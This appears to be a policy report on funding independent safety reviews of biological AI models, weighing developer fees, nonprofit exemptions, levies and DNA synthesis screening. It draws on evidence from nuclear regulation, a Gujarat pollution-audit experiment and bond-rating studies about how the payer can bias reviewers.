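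The court had suggested a different justification, that education might benefit society in ways too large for tuition and other prices to capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked for comments on this idea and received little support. According to the NRC, the objectors included hospitals, utilities and fuel plants, which it had expected to value an educated nuclear workforce. The NRC reluctantly withdrew the exemption in July 1993, as its *NRC Reinstates Annual Fee Exemption for Nonprofit Educational Institutions* (1994) describes, and universities then owed $62,100 a year for each research reactor.

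Ten days after the NRC published the new fees, a group of universities petitioned it to reconsider. The rule's official file, *Documents Comprising Regulatory History for Final Rule* (Lessler, 1994), shows why the agency changed its mind. The petition relied on a letter from the economist Alfred Kahn, who described freely published university research as a classic public good. NRC staff visited campuses, and the agency hired its own economist. Many universities wrote that the fees would consume their whole budget for running a reactor or using nuclear material. The NRC restored the exemption on 17 March 1994.

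The NRC's final reasoning was that published knowledge is a public good, not that universities are poor or do good. A university can't recover the cost of producing such knowledge, and without a subsidy may not produce it at all. The NRC refused the same relief to nuclear medicine practices, although they too said they couldn't recoup their fees, because treatment helps individual patients and a clinic can charge for it.

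This reasoning suits a model like RFdiffusion, which anyone can copy for free. But if an authority exempted only freely downloadable models, a laboratory could avoid the fee by publishing its weights, which might be what a reviewer wanted to prevent. It would be safer to exempt non-commercial research whether the laboratory published the model or ran it on a controlled platform.

### Who covers the universities

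When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restored the exemption, it expected power companies to cover the cost in later years unless Congress changed the law. NRC staff recommended that change, partly because other licensees resented paying for work that didn't benefit them, according to an NRC fee policy study. Taxpayers now pay instead. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $13.7 million for fiscal 2026, which the agency leaves out of the total it must recover in fees.

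Power companies could easily have afforded the $13.7 million for exempt institutions, which account for only 1.4% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Divided among the 95 operating reactors, it comes to about $144,000 each, which would add 2.6% to an annual fee of $5.55 million.

For biological models, the proportions are nearly the reverse. Suppose companies build 80 of the 800 models and nonprofits build 720. If nonprofits pay nothing, companies have to pay $157,500 per model, of which $141,750 covers reviews of nonprofit models. The table shows what happens if nonprofits pay something.

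| What nonprofits pay | Fee per company model | Fee per nonprofit model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as companies | $15,750 | $15,750 |
| A quarter of the company fee | $48,500 | $12,100 |
| A tenth of the company fee | $82,900 | $8,300 |
| The cost of triage | $139,500 | $2,000 |
| Nothing | $157,500 | $0 |

A discount as large as the FDA's for small device companies would barely help nonprofits, which would still pay $12,100 because there are so few companies to make up the difference. Charging nonprofits for triage is more reasonable, but it would lower the company fee by only $18,000.

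A fee of $157,500 is close to what the FDA charges a small business to review a high-risk device. It would be trivial for a company as well funded as Isomorphic Labs. For a start-up with $2 million, it would be 8% of its money, and if the start-up's model were harmless, it would be paying almost 80 times the cost of triage. Some companies would try to avoid the fee, such as by having a university partner submit the model. If 10 of the 80 companies did this, the fee for the rest would rise to $180,000, and if half did, it would rise to $315,000.

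The budget may also be too low for a public authority. The earlier estimates assumed reviewers would cost $100 an hour, but the NRC charges $337, of which only about $154 covers pay and benefits for staff who do the work directly. At $337 an hour, triage and computer-based reviews would cost $15.5 million, and the whole scheme would cost $23.5 million even if laboratory prices stayed the same. With nonprofits exempt, companies would then pay almost $294,000 per model. A small authority might have lower overheads than a nuclear regulator, but $100 an hour looks optimistic.

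Company fees alone are therefore probably too narrow a base. The NRC has faced this problem on a small scale, because most licensees in the class that includes research reactors are exempt from its fees. To keep the remaining licensees' fees fair and stable, it raised the taxpayers' share of the class's costs from $1.3 million to $7.5 million in fiscal 2026. A similar compromise for biological models would raise $1.26 million by charging companies the $15,750 average, and public money would have to cover the other $11.3 million.

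### Levies and access charges

A levy on firms that don't submit models could replace that public money. DNA synthesis companies are one candidate, because they turn digital designs into physical material. If taxable sales were $1 billion a year (an assumption, not a market estimate), a 1.26% levy would raise the full $12.6 million and add $6.30 to a $500 order.

But universities buy synthetic DNA too. If they accounted for half of those sales and the suppliers passed on the levy, $6.3 million of it would come out of research budgets. It would also be odd to charge suppliers that already pay to screen orders for dangerous sequences. A lower rate for firms that screen well would help, but buyers could still avoid the levy by ordering from a country without one.

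Large AI companies could pay more easily. A company at the threshold of the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year. If four such companies split the $12.6 million, each would pay $3.15 million, or roughly 0.2% of its revenue. Some large technology companies, such as NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, have a clear connection to the field. A company that only makes chatbots could fairly object to paying for a review of someone else's protein model. The best answer is probably that chatbots may help inexperienced people use specialised biological models, though the strength of this answer depends on how much they help.

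Either levy would probably need a new law in the United States. The general statute on federal fees lets agencies recover the cost of services to "identifiable recipients", and a DNA supplier with no model under review isn't receiving a service.

An access charge is fairer in principle, since a drug company that profits from an academic model would help pay for its review. But it works only if the developer controls access. Going by Epoch AI's survey, that would be true of about 30 of the 800 models. Those 30 would each have to bring in more than $400,000 to cover the whole budget. An access charge makes more sense as a way for those few developers to pay for their own reviews.

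### Boundary cases

The nuclear fee exemption would be too narrow for biological models. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual Fees for Reactor Licenses and Fuel Cycle Licenses and Materials Licenses* limits it to accredited, degree-granting institutions whose main function is education. The University of Washington would qualify, but a nonprofit research institute like Arc presumably wouldn't. In 1994 the NRC said it didn't have enough information to exempt research institutes as a group, so it let them apply individually. An authority for biological models would do better to exempt research institutes from the start.

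University spin-offs complicate the exemption, because their founders could have the university submit a model free of charge, then move it into a company a month later. To prevent this, the authority could ask who holds the commercial rights when the university submits the model, and charge any company that already has an exclusive licence or an option to buy one. A small company should pay less, but the authority should count the income of any parent company, as the FDA does when deciding who qualifies for its device discounts.

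In a joint project, the authority could base the fee on the company's share of the resources, with donated computing valued at its market price. A company that supplied half the resources would owe $78,750 under the full exemption. If any corporate gift triggered the whole fee, laboratories might refuse useful donations. Charging only above a minimum share, perhaps a quarter of the project's cost, would let a project like RFdiffusion accept some free cloud computing without incurring a fee.

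Some nonprofit models will earn money only later. The nuclear exemption doesn't cover licences for paid services to others or for distributing radioactive material. A biological scheme could likewise charge the fee when the developer first sells a commercial licence. If 5% of the 720 nonprofit models reached that point and each developer paid $15,750 per model, the fees would raise $567,000, less than 5% of the annual budget. Charging the full $157,500 would raise up to ten times as much, but a university might abandon a licence worth less than the fee. Capping the fee at a share of the licence income would avoid that.

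## The case against paid review of most academic models

Many scientists who build biological models doubt that independent safety reviews are worth paying for, at least for most models. They argue that a typical model adds little to what a skilled person could already do, and that nobody has good tests for the exceptions. They would rather spend scarce biosecurity money at the point where someone turns a design into physical DNA.

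Members of the Rosetta Commons, a network of more than 100 laboratories that is home to RFdiffusion, presented much of this case to NIST in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). They wrote as individuals, and although the network's director endorsed their comments, the comments aren't the network's official position. The response draws on a survey of at most 54 people, about three-quarters of whom answered during a conference in Denmark.

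### How much risk a model adds

A protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein. Curtis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to ask how much a model adds to existing methods. Anyone trying to make a new biological weapon would need money, laboratory skill and a reason to prefer an AI tool to conventional methods, and few people have all three.

Dangerous abilities also tend to be useful. A model that predicts how tightly a coronavirus protein binds to human cells could help someone design a worse variant, or help a vaccine developer prepare for one. A reviewer who found this ability still wouldn't know whether releasing the model was a mistake.

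This argument is plausible for most models, but it isn't based on measurements. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on the risks of computational research, and they want any restrictions to rest on such evidence. Someone has to pay for the evaluations that would produce it. They seem to accept this, since they call for making robust evaluations a top priority, but they oppose trying to evaluate every model, which they describe as "both impractical and unnecessary".

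Making designs work may not stay difficult, either. At a workshop in January 2025, protein designers stressed how many candidates they have to test to find a good one. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), Rivera (2025) agrees but expects models to produce more reliable designs soon.

### Whether the tests are good enough

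No single test would suit every biological model. RFdiffusion generates the backbone of a protein, ProteinMPNN proposes amino acids to fit a backbone, and AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape from a sequence. An evaluator also cannot check whether such a model refuses harmful requests, because a string of amino acids does not indicate what the user wants it for.

Curtis and colleagues found only a few developers who had assessed a model's risks, and no common method. In one case, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a model of viral genomes called Protein Set Transformer. They calculated what share of the viruses in their training data infect humans and other mammals, and asked independent experts to consider the model's impact before release. This probably cost very little. But Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer that had decided in advance what result would require a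 precaution.

A laboratory that paid $75,000 for a review today might therefore get a report with no agreed way to interpret it. Rivera similarly argues that the usual accuracy scores, which compare a model's rankings of proteins with laboratory results, show how well a model works but are hard to translate into a level of risk. RAND's index and NTI's planned reporting template should help, but neither specifies what result should lead a laboratory to hold a model back.

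It is also hard to choose which models to test. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological data using more than 10^23 computing operations. AlphaFold 3 used 1.38 × 10^23, according to Rivera, so it would have been covered. RFdiffusion used 2.14 × 10^20, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold, although Rivera thinks designing new proteins could be more hazardous than predicting structures.

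The most difficult example for paid review is GEMME, a small model that predicts the effects of mutations. It ranked tenth of 72 models on the ProteinGym benchmark, and Curtis and colleagues call it one of the most effective at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. It trains on an ordinary laptop in minutes. A $77,000 review would cost far more than training such a model, and keeping the model private would achieve little, because anyone with the published method and suitable data could rebuild it.

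### The cost that Rivera calls prohibitive

Rivera writes that managed access, in which only approved users can run a model, would be prohibitively expensive for the academic groups that commonly build biological AI models. A laboratory would need servers, people to build and maintain the interface, and some way to decide which users to trust. Rivera doesn't estimate what a review would cost, so the paper isn't evidence that academic laboratories can't afford one.

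The two costs are connected, though, because a laboratory might need managed access after a bad review. Half an engineer's time, at the $75 an hour assumed earlier, would cost about $75,000 a year, excluding servers. That annual cost is as much as the price of a computer-based review. Curtis and colleagues warn that if a small group can't meet a requirement to control access, its model may become unavailable to everyone.

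Rivera recommends that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models, and Curtis and colleagues also ask for outside support. If a government required reviews without offering such help, many laboratories could respond to a bad result only by publishing anyway or not publishing at all.

The survey also contains an argument *for* independent review. Most respondents didn't believe the safety reasons developers gave for restricting access to protein design tools. Some researchers suspected that Google DeepMind had commercial motives when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations. They might accept the same decision more readily from an evaluator with no commercial interest in the model.

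### The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA

Curtis and colleagues want the government to prioritize synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check what customers order and who they are. US policy has since moved in that direction. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.

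NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires suppliers to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with a system that NIST has verified. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The benchtop machines they sell must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. If a recipient breaks the rules, the government can cut it off for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

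Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The health department will now keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy places compliance duties on suppliers and their customers and "not necessarily" on the developers of biological models. The July policy on high-risk research exempts most purely computational work, so a laboratory that only trains and publishes a model will usually have no outside review to pay for under either policy.

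Many model developers support this emphasis. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that David Baker, whose laboratory built RFdiffusion, joined other scientists and technology executives in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies, rather than the model developers, would bear the initial cost of screening.

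### Who pays for screening in the end

Suppliers will initially pay for the screening system, customer checks and records, and will presumably recover most of that through higher prices. In 2024 Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA were federally funded, according to a WIRED podcast transcript on Podchaser. If those customers also account for three-quarters of spending, and suppliers raise all their prices equally, federally funded organisations will pay about three-quarters of the cost.

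Universities could pay a larger share of screening costs. Federally funded laboratories will have to use approved suppliers, while private buyers can go elsewhere. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An approved supplier might therefore keep prices low for private buyers and charge universities more, although competition from other approved suppliers would limit this.

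No published figure seems to exist for how much screening adds to the price of an order. If it added 1%, a laboratory that spent $20,000 a year on synthetic DNA would pay an extra $200. On the earlier assumption of $1 billion in annual sales, the total would be $10 million, of which federally funded buyers would pay about $7.5 million. At 1.26%, screening would cost as much as reviewing models worldwide, so it isn't necessarily the cheaper option. The additional cost should be lower than these totals, though, because companies making up about 80% of the industry had already pledged to vet orders, according to the same podcast.

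Universities also have to make sure their researchers buy from the right companies. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. A university already at the federal cap on administrative overhead couldn't recover that cost. Taxpayers will pay for NIST's part directly.

Most of the money will therefore probably come out of research budgets, as it would if research funders paid for model reviews, but the cost will be spread across many more laboratories. Any laboratory that buys DNA will pay a little, even if it has never built a model, while one that publishes a risky model will pay nothing if it doesn't buy DNA.

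### Choosing between models and synthesis

The best argument for funding synthesis screening is that it can catch a dangerous design from any source, whereas a review covers only one model. The design could come from a reviewed model, a stranger's modified copy of Evo 2 or a person working without AI.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening may also spread abroad more easily than model review. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt US rules to keep access to the American market. A foreign laboratory that gives its model away has no sales to lose, so it lacks this incentive to follow US rules on model review.

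However, most of the money for screening will come from DNA buyers, who wouldn't otherwise have spent it on reviewing models. The choice between funding screening and funding model review is more real at NIST, which has to write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and can't be sure of getting the money. CAISI, the obvious federal body to test biological models, is part of NIST. If Congress gave NIST an extra $5 million to use as it liked, the agency would find it hard to justify spending the money on academic models before the screening standards were finished.

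Philanthropies face the choice too. Sentinel Bio, which paid for Epoch AI's survey, also funds work on DNA screening. By 2030, it wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap for legitimate buyers (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if it meets these goals, as many as a fifth of companies might not be screening properly.

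### What screening can miss

Supporters of model review reply that screening is weakest against the designs that advanced models might produce. Most screening software checks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and a new protein could do the same damage without resembling any of them. Rivera cites a study in which several popular tools missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. The tools' developers then updated them. Rivera wants funding for software that predicts what a sequence does, as do Curtis and colleagues, and protein designers are well placed to build it.

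The policy has gaps as well. Esvelt worries that someone could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States or to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

Suppose approved suppliers miss 10% of dangerous AI-designed orders. Software that cut this to 5% would halve the risk from orders placed with them. A review scheme that prevented half of the dangerous designs would also halve it, so the better choice would depend on price. But better software wouldn't stop a buyer from using a supplier that doesn't screen, while the review scheme would still help in that case. Closing that gap takes a law requiring every supplier to screen, which NTI wants Congress to pass.

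Developers can repair a screening tool after someone finds a flaw, but Rivera notes that nobody can effectively monitor or control how a model is used once it is open. The most robust precautions for an open model are therefore probably those taken before release. This is a good reason to review a model that could do something new and dangerous, but not one like GEMME, which others could easily recreate.

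### Where the two sides agree

The main advocates of review want it only for a narrow set of models, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. Rivera recommends a narrow definition of the computational pathogen research that needs extra scrutiny. Federally funded projects that met this definition would need a review by their institution before the grant and an evaluation for dangerous capabilities before release. Curtis and colleagues would also evaluate only the models most likely to have such capabilities. Both sides accept some form of triage and would exempt low-risk work from further scrutiny.

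The two sides disagree more about what to do before the tests improve. Curtis and colleagues want precautions in proportion to demonstrated risk, whereas supporters of review would check the most worrying models before anyone had demonstrated harm. Curtis and colleagues also suggest that NIST or another agency provide evaluation toolkits and expert advice while researchers are still planning a model. This would cost a laboratory less than hiring an evaluator, and the advice would come early enough to change the training data.

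One compromise would be to start triaging all 800 models a year, at $1.6 million, and for now spend most of the $3 million for computer-based reviews on developing better tests. Meanwhile, independent experts could look at the 40 flagged models, much as they did for Protein Set Transformer. At 20 hours a model and $100 an hour, this would cost $80,000 in total. But a quick expert reading could miss something a proper test would have found, and the weights would then be public for good.

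## Whether the payer influences what the reviewer finds

Critics of making developers pay worry that reviewers who depend on developers for income will go easy on them. Supporters can reply that accreditation keeps reviewers honest, and that governments and foundations also have reasons to prefer one result over another. Nobody seems to have tested these claims on biological AI models, so the best evidence comes from pollution control and bond ratings.

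### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An auditor couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and people in the industry told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

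Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

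- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

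Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the colleges' readings. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. Such false readings were about 80% less likely under the new system.

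Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system. So the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the new system. This suggests that accrediting good evaluators of biological models isn't enough if the terms of their work reward leniency.

Emissions at plants in the new system were also 28% lower about six months after the last audits, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. An accurate review of a biological model might change little if nobody had the power to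 act on it.

### What the experiment says about payment

The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a pool. Two comparisons suggest that checking mattered. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, and auditors in the old system reported more accurately after a recent surprise check on one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

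Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A flat fee does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and assigning the auditor does little if the fee won't cover the work. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the whole package works, but it doesn't show that changing the payer alone is enough.

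Under Gujarat's later reform, plants still pay for their audits, but since 2015 the price has been fixed and software has assigned auditors at random, according to J-PAL. There seems to be no published test of whether this version works as well as the original.

Some of the package would be easier to apply to biological models than to factories, because a second evaluator can rerun a computer-based test on the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But two honest experts could still disagree about whether a capability would help an attacker.

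Underpaying reviewers might do more damage in model review than in pollution control. A pollution auditor who skips a measurement has to make up a number, but an evaluator who makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities can, without lying, report a low score that makes the model look safe. A laboratory that chose the cheapest evaluator could end up with a lenient review even if nobody intended it.

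### Evidence from bond ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged them too.

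S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. This is consistent with paying clients having some influence, although the effect was fairly small.

If ratings rise when issuers pay for them, they aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, and interprets the higher ratings as better informed. One possible reason is that a paying client shares more information.

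More recent comparisons don't clearly favour either payer. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. An agency's quality may matter at least as much as who pays it.

Investors who pay for ratings can influence them too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients would prefer, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Having someone other than the reviewed party pay may therefore only change the direction of the bias.

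It may also be hard to get enough people to pay. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) finds, in a theoretical model, that investor-paid ratings can be more accurate but still fail to dominate the market, partly because some investors free-ride on others. Drug companies that use an open biological model would be similarly tempted to let a competitor pay for the model's review.

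### How AI evaluators are funded

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues say that organisations that assess AI models generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They suggest several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry levy, but recommend none of them yet because the evidence is so limited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades of independence for auditors. The highest grade requires that someone other than the audited party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have an enforceable right of access.

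An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to avoid losing access to a company's future models. This pressure should be weaker for open academic models, which anyone can test after release. Before release, the evaluator still needs the laboratory's cooperation, which a law or grant condition could require.

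Evaluators differ in how much they disclose about their income. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. It also names its main donors and discloses a small contract with the European AI Office.

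Epoch AI, the research institute that surveyed biological models, gives more detail about its funding. *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more by date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also helped pay for RFdiffusion. Readers should be able to see that overlap, though it is not evidence of bias.

SecureBio's disclosure in its paper on testing AI agents is less complete. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations" for funding the work. Major AI companies use the resulting tests, and a reader can't tell from this wording whether any of those companies helped fund the work.

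Accredited evaluators of biological models could reasonably be required to publish all large fees and donations they receive, with free computing listed at its market value. A threshold of $70,000 would be just low enough to include the fee for one $75,000 review.

### How each payer might influence a review

There is little direct evidence on academic reviews, so this paragraph is mostly inference. A laboratory that pays for its own review can look for a lenient evaluator, and a ban on fees that depend on the result, like the one for yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act, wouldn't prevent that. However, a laboratory might need a computer-based review only once every few years, so the evaluator would have little repeat business to lose by being strict. The bond study also suggests that the payer would have less influence in such cases, since S&P's ratings rose only where the fees or the issuer's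 incentives were larger.

The risk of a lenient review remains, because a reputation for leniency can attract other laboratories. A university that chose one evaluator for all its laboratories would also be a more valuable client than any single laboratory. A large corporate partner might be more valuable still.

A government agency that funds a model and then judges it has a conflict of interest, because a bad result could make its grant look like a mistake. On the other hand, officials may get more blame for an accident than for delaying a useful model, which would push them towards strictness. Having a different agency choose the evaluator would reduce the conflict of interest but not the pressure to be strict. User fees add the risk that the reviewing authority becomes too dependent on developers as a group, which is a common criticism of the FDA.

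Foundation funding could bias a review in either direction. A foundation that paid for a protein model presumably wants it released. A biosecurity foundation might find an alarming result more useful, because it would support the case for more biosecurity work. An evaluator that relied on such a foundation for funding could become too quick to see danger, and a false alarm might keep a good vaccine tool from other scientists.

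### Separating payment from choice

The simplest way to reduce these pressures is to stop the payer from choosing the reviewer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that an independent nonprofit select the assessors and pay them from a fund it runs. Leading AI companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the article estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion by top companies. It also recommends rotating assessors and giving them a protected way to report interference.

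A fund for biological models could take money from developers, governments and foundations. Its staff would randomly assign each flagged model to an accredited evaluator with the right expertise and no financial tie to the developer or its main funders. The fund would pay a fixed price for each type of model, whatever the result. It would publish the evaluators' methods, except for details that could help someone misuse a model or prepare it to pass the test.

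The fixed price has to cover a proper review. In Gujarat, the pooled fee was almost twice what plants in the old system paid. If $75,000 bought only a superficial test, random assignment wouldn't improve the test.

The table estimates the extra cost for the earlier illustration of 800 models a year, with staff and experts at $100 an hour.

| Addition | Amount of work | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
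| Repeat a fifth of computer-based reviews | 8 reviews at half price | $300,000 |
| Repeat triage for a tenth of the models it cleared | 76 models at $2,000 | $152,000 |
| Have a second expert check the laboratory data | 8 studies, 100 hours each | $80,000 |
| Assign evaluators and manage the fund | 3,500 hours, or about two staff | $350,000 |

The total is $882,000, which would add 7% to the $12.6 million bill. For comparison, Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the Gujarat reform at $1,300 per plant, including pollution-control equipment, and the benefits at $7,300. A similar calculation for biological models would require knowing how much harm the reviews would prevent.

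Eight repeat reviews a year wouldn't catch every problem. Suppose four evaluators each had two reviews repeated, and one of them softened its findings in a quarter of its reviews. Even if a repeat always exposed the softening, the chance of catching that evaluator would be only 44% in the first year and 82% after three years. Spot checks on this scale would therefore be better at detecting repeated leniency than a single lenient review.

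Random assignment is also impossible if only one evaluator can test a given kind of model. The laboratory then couldn't choose among evaluators, but nobody could repeat the review. A government institute or an evaluator from another country might have to do the checks.

Repeat checks may also be the easiest part of the scheme to drop. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, and introduced the first two in 2015. It still hadn't introduced on-site repeat checks in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the experiment. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. A fund for biological models could guard against this by setting aside the $300,000 for repeat reviews at the start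 of each year.

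## Whether the cost changes where and whether models are built

A $75,000 computer-based review costs 15 times as much as a $5,000 training run, but only 1.5% as much as a $5 million one. Real training runs vary even more. Among models for which Epoch AI found an estimate, training used between 10^17 and 10^24 computing operations. Epoch AI compares the low end to a day on one processor and puts the cost of the high end in the "high millions" of dollars. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) calculates that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model that falls between these extremes, on eight processors for four weeks would have cost about $10,000 at the time.

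The table compares review prices with these training costs, assuming $2 an hour for a processor and $8 million for the largest run.

| Training run | Computing cost | Triage ($2,000) | Computer-based review ($75,000) | Laboratory review ($1 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One processor for a day | $48 | 42 times | 1,560 times | 20,800 times |
| RoseTTAFold | $10,000 | 20% | 7.5 times | 100 times |
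| Largest biological run | $8 million | 0.03% | 0.9% | 12.5% |

A flat charge therefore burdens small laboratories most, though comparing computing bills alone overstates the difference, because most of the cost of a small model is people's time. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier, a researcher who spends a year on a model costs about $150,000. With $5,000 of computing, the total is $155,000, and a review adds 48% to that.

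Few developers would face that charge. If triage flags 40 of 800 models a year and their developers abandon them all, the other 95% would still be built, although the lost models might include some of the most useful ones for vaccine design. A flat user fee with no exemption would charge all 800 developers $15,750 each, more than three times the cost of a $5,000 training run.

### How a laboratory might respond

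Supporters of charging developers hope that a laboratory expecting to pay for a review will leave out risky data it doesn't need. The other likely responses either hinder research or defeat the purpose of the review.

Dropping the project makes most sense for a laboratory that knows about the bill in advance and can't pay it. A laboratory surprised by the bill at the end has already done the work, so it is more likely to publish a paper and keep the weights private. Many developers already do something like this. Only about 23% of the models on Epoch AI's list have open weights, while 46% have public training data and 28% public training code. If a rule applied only to publishing weights, a laboratory could publish its code and data and let other people train the model. Training a small model might take them a day, so the rule would achieve very little.

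A company could take over a model and pay for its review, but this is realistic only if the model has commercial value, and the company would probably keep the model to itself.

Moving abroad is easiest for a team that already has a foreign partner. Most of the models on Epoch AI's list come from the United States and China, with far fewer from Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Of the 865 models with data on their developers' organisations, 249 (29%) involved more than one country. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI records where an organisation has its headquarters, not where its researchers work. If flagged models are as international as the rest, about 12 of the 40 would have a foreign partner who could train the model and publish it, though some of those partners would be in countries with the same rule.

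Finally, a laboratory could adapt an existing open model instead of training a new one, as was done for about a fifth of the listed models. A review rule would make this option more attractive only if it exempted fine-tuned models or allowed them a cheaper review.

Each payment arrangement would affect these responses differently. The entries below are judgements, not measurements.

| Response | Developer pays | Government pays | Funder pays | User fee, nonprofits exempt |
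| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not built | Likely for small laboratories | Unlikely unless queues are long | Unlikely if the grant grows to cover the review | Unlikely for nonprofits, likelier for start-ups |
| Built but not released | Likely if the bill comes late | Possible if the review is slow | Less likely, since a funder can withhold a final payment | Possible if the review is slow |
| Moves to a company | Likelier, since a company can pay | Little reason to | Possible, to escape the grant condition | Reversed: companies gain by using a university |
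| Moves abroad | Possible with a foreign partner | Little reason to | Hard while the grant pays for the work | Possible for companies |
| Replaced by fine-tuning | Likely if fine-tuned models are exempt | Only to save time | Only to save time | Likeliest for companies |

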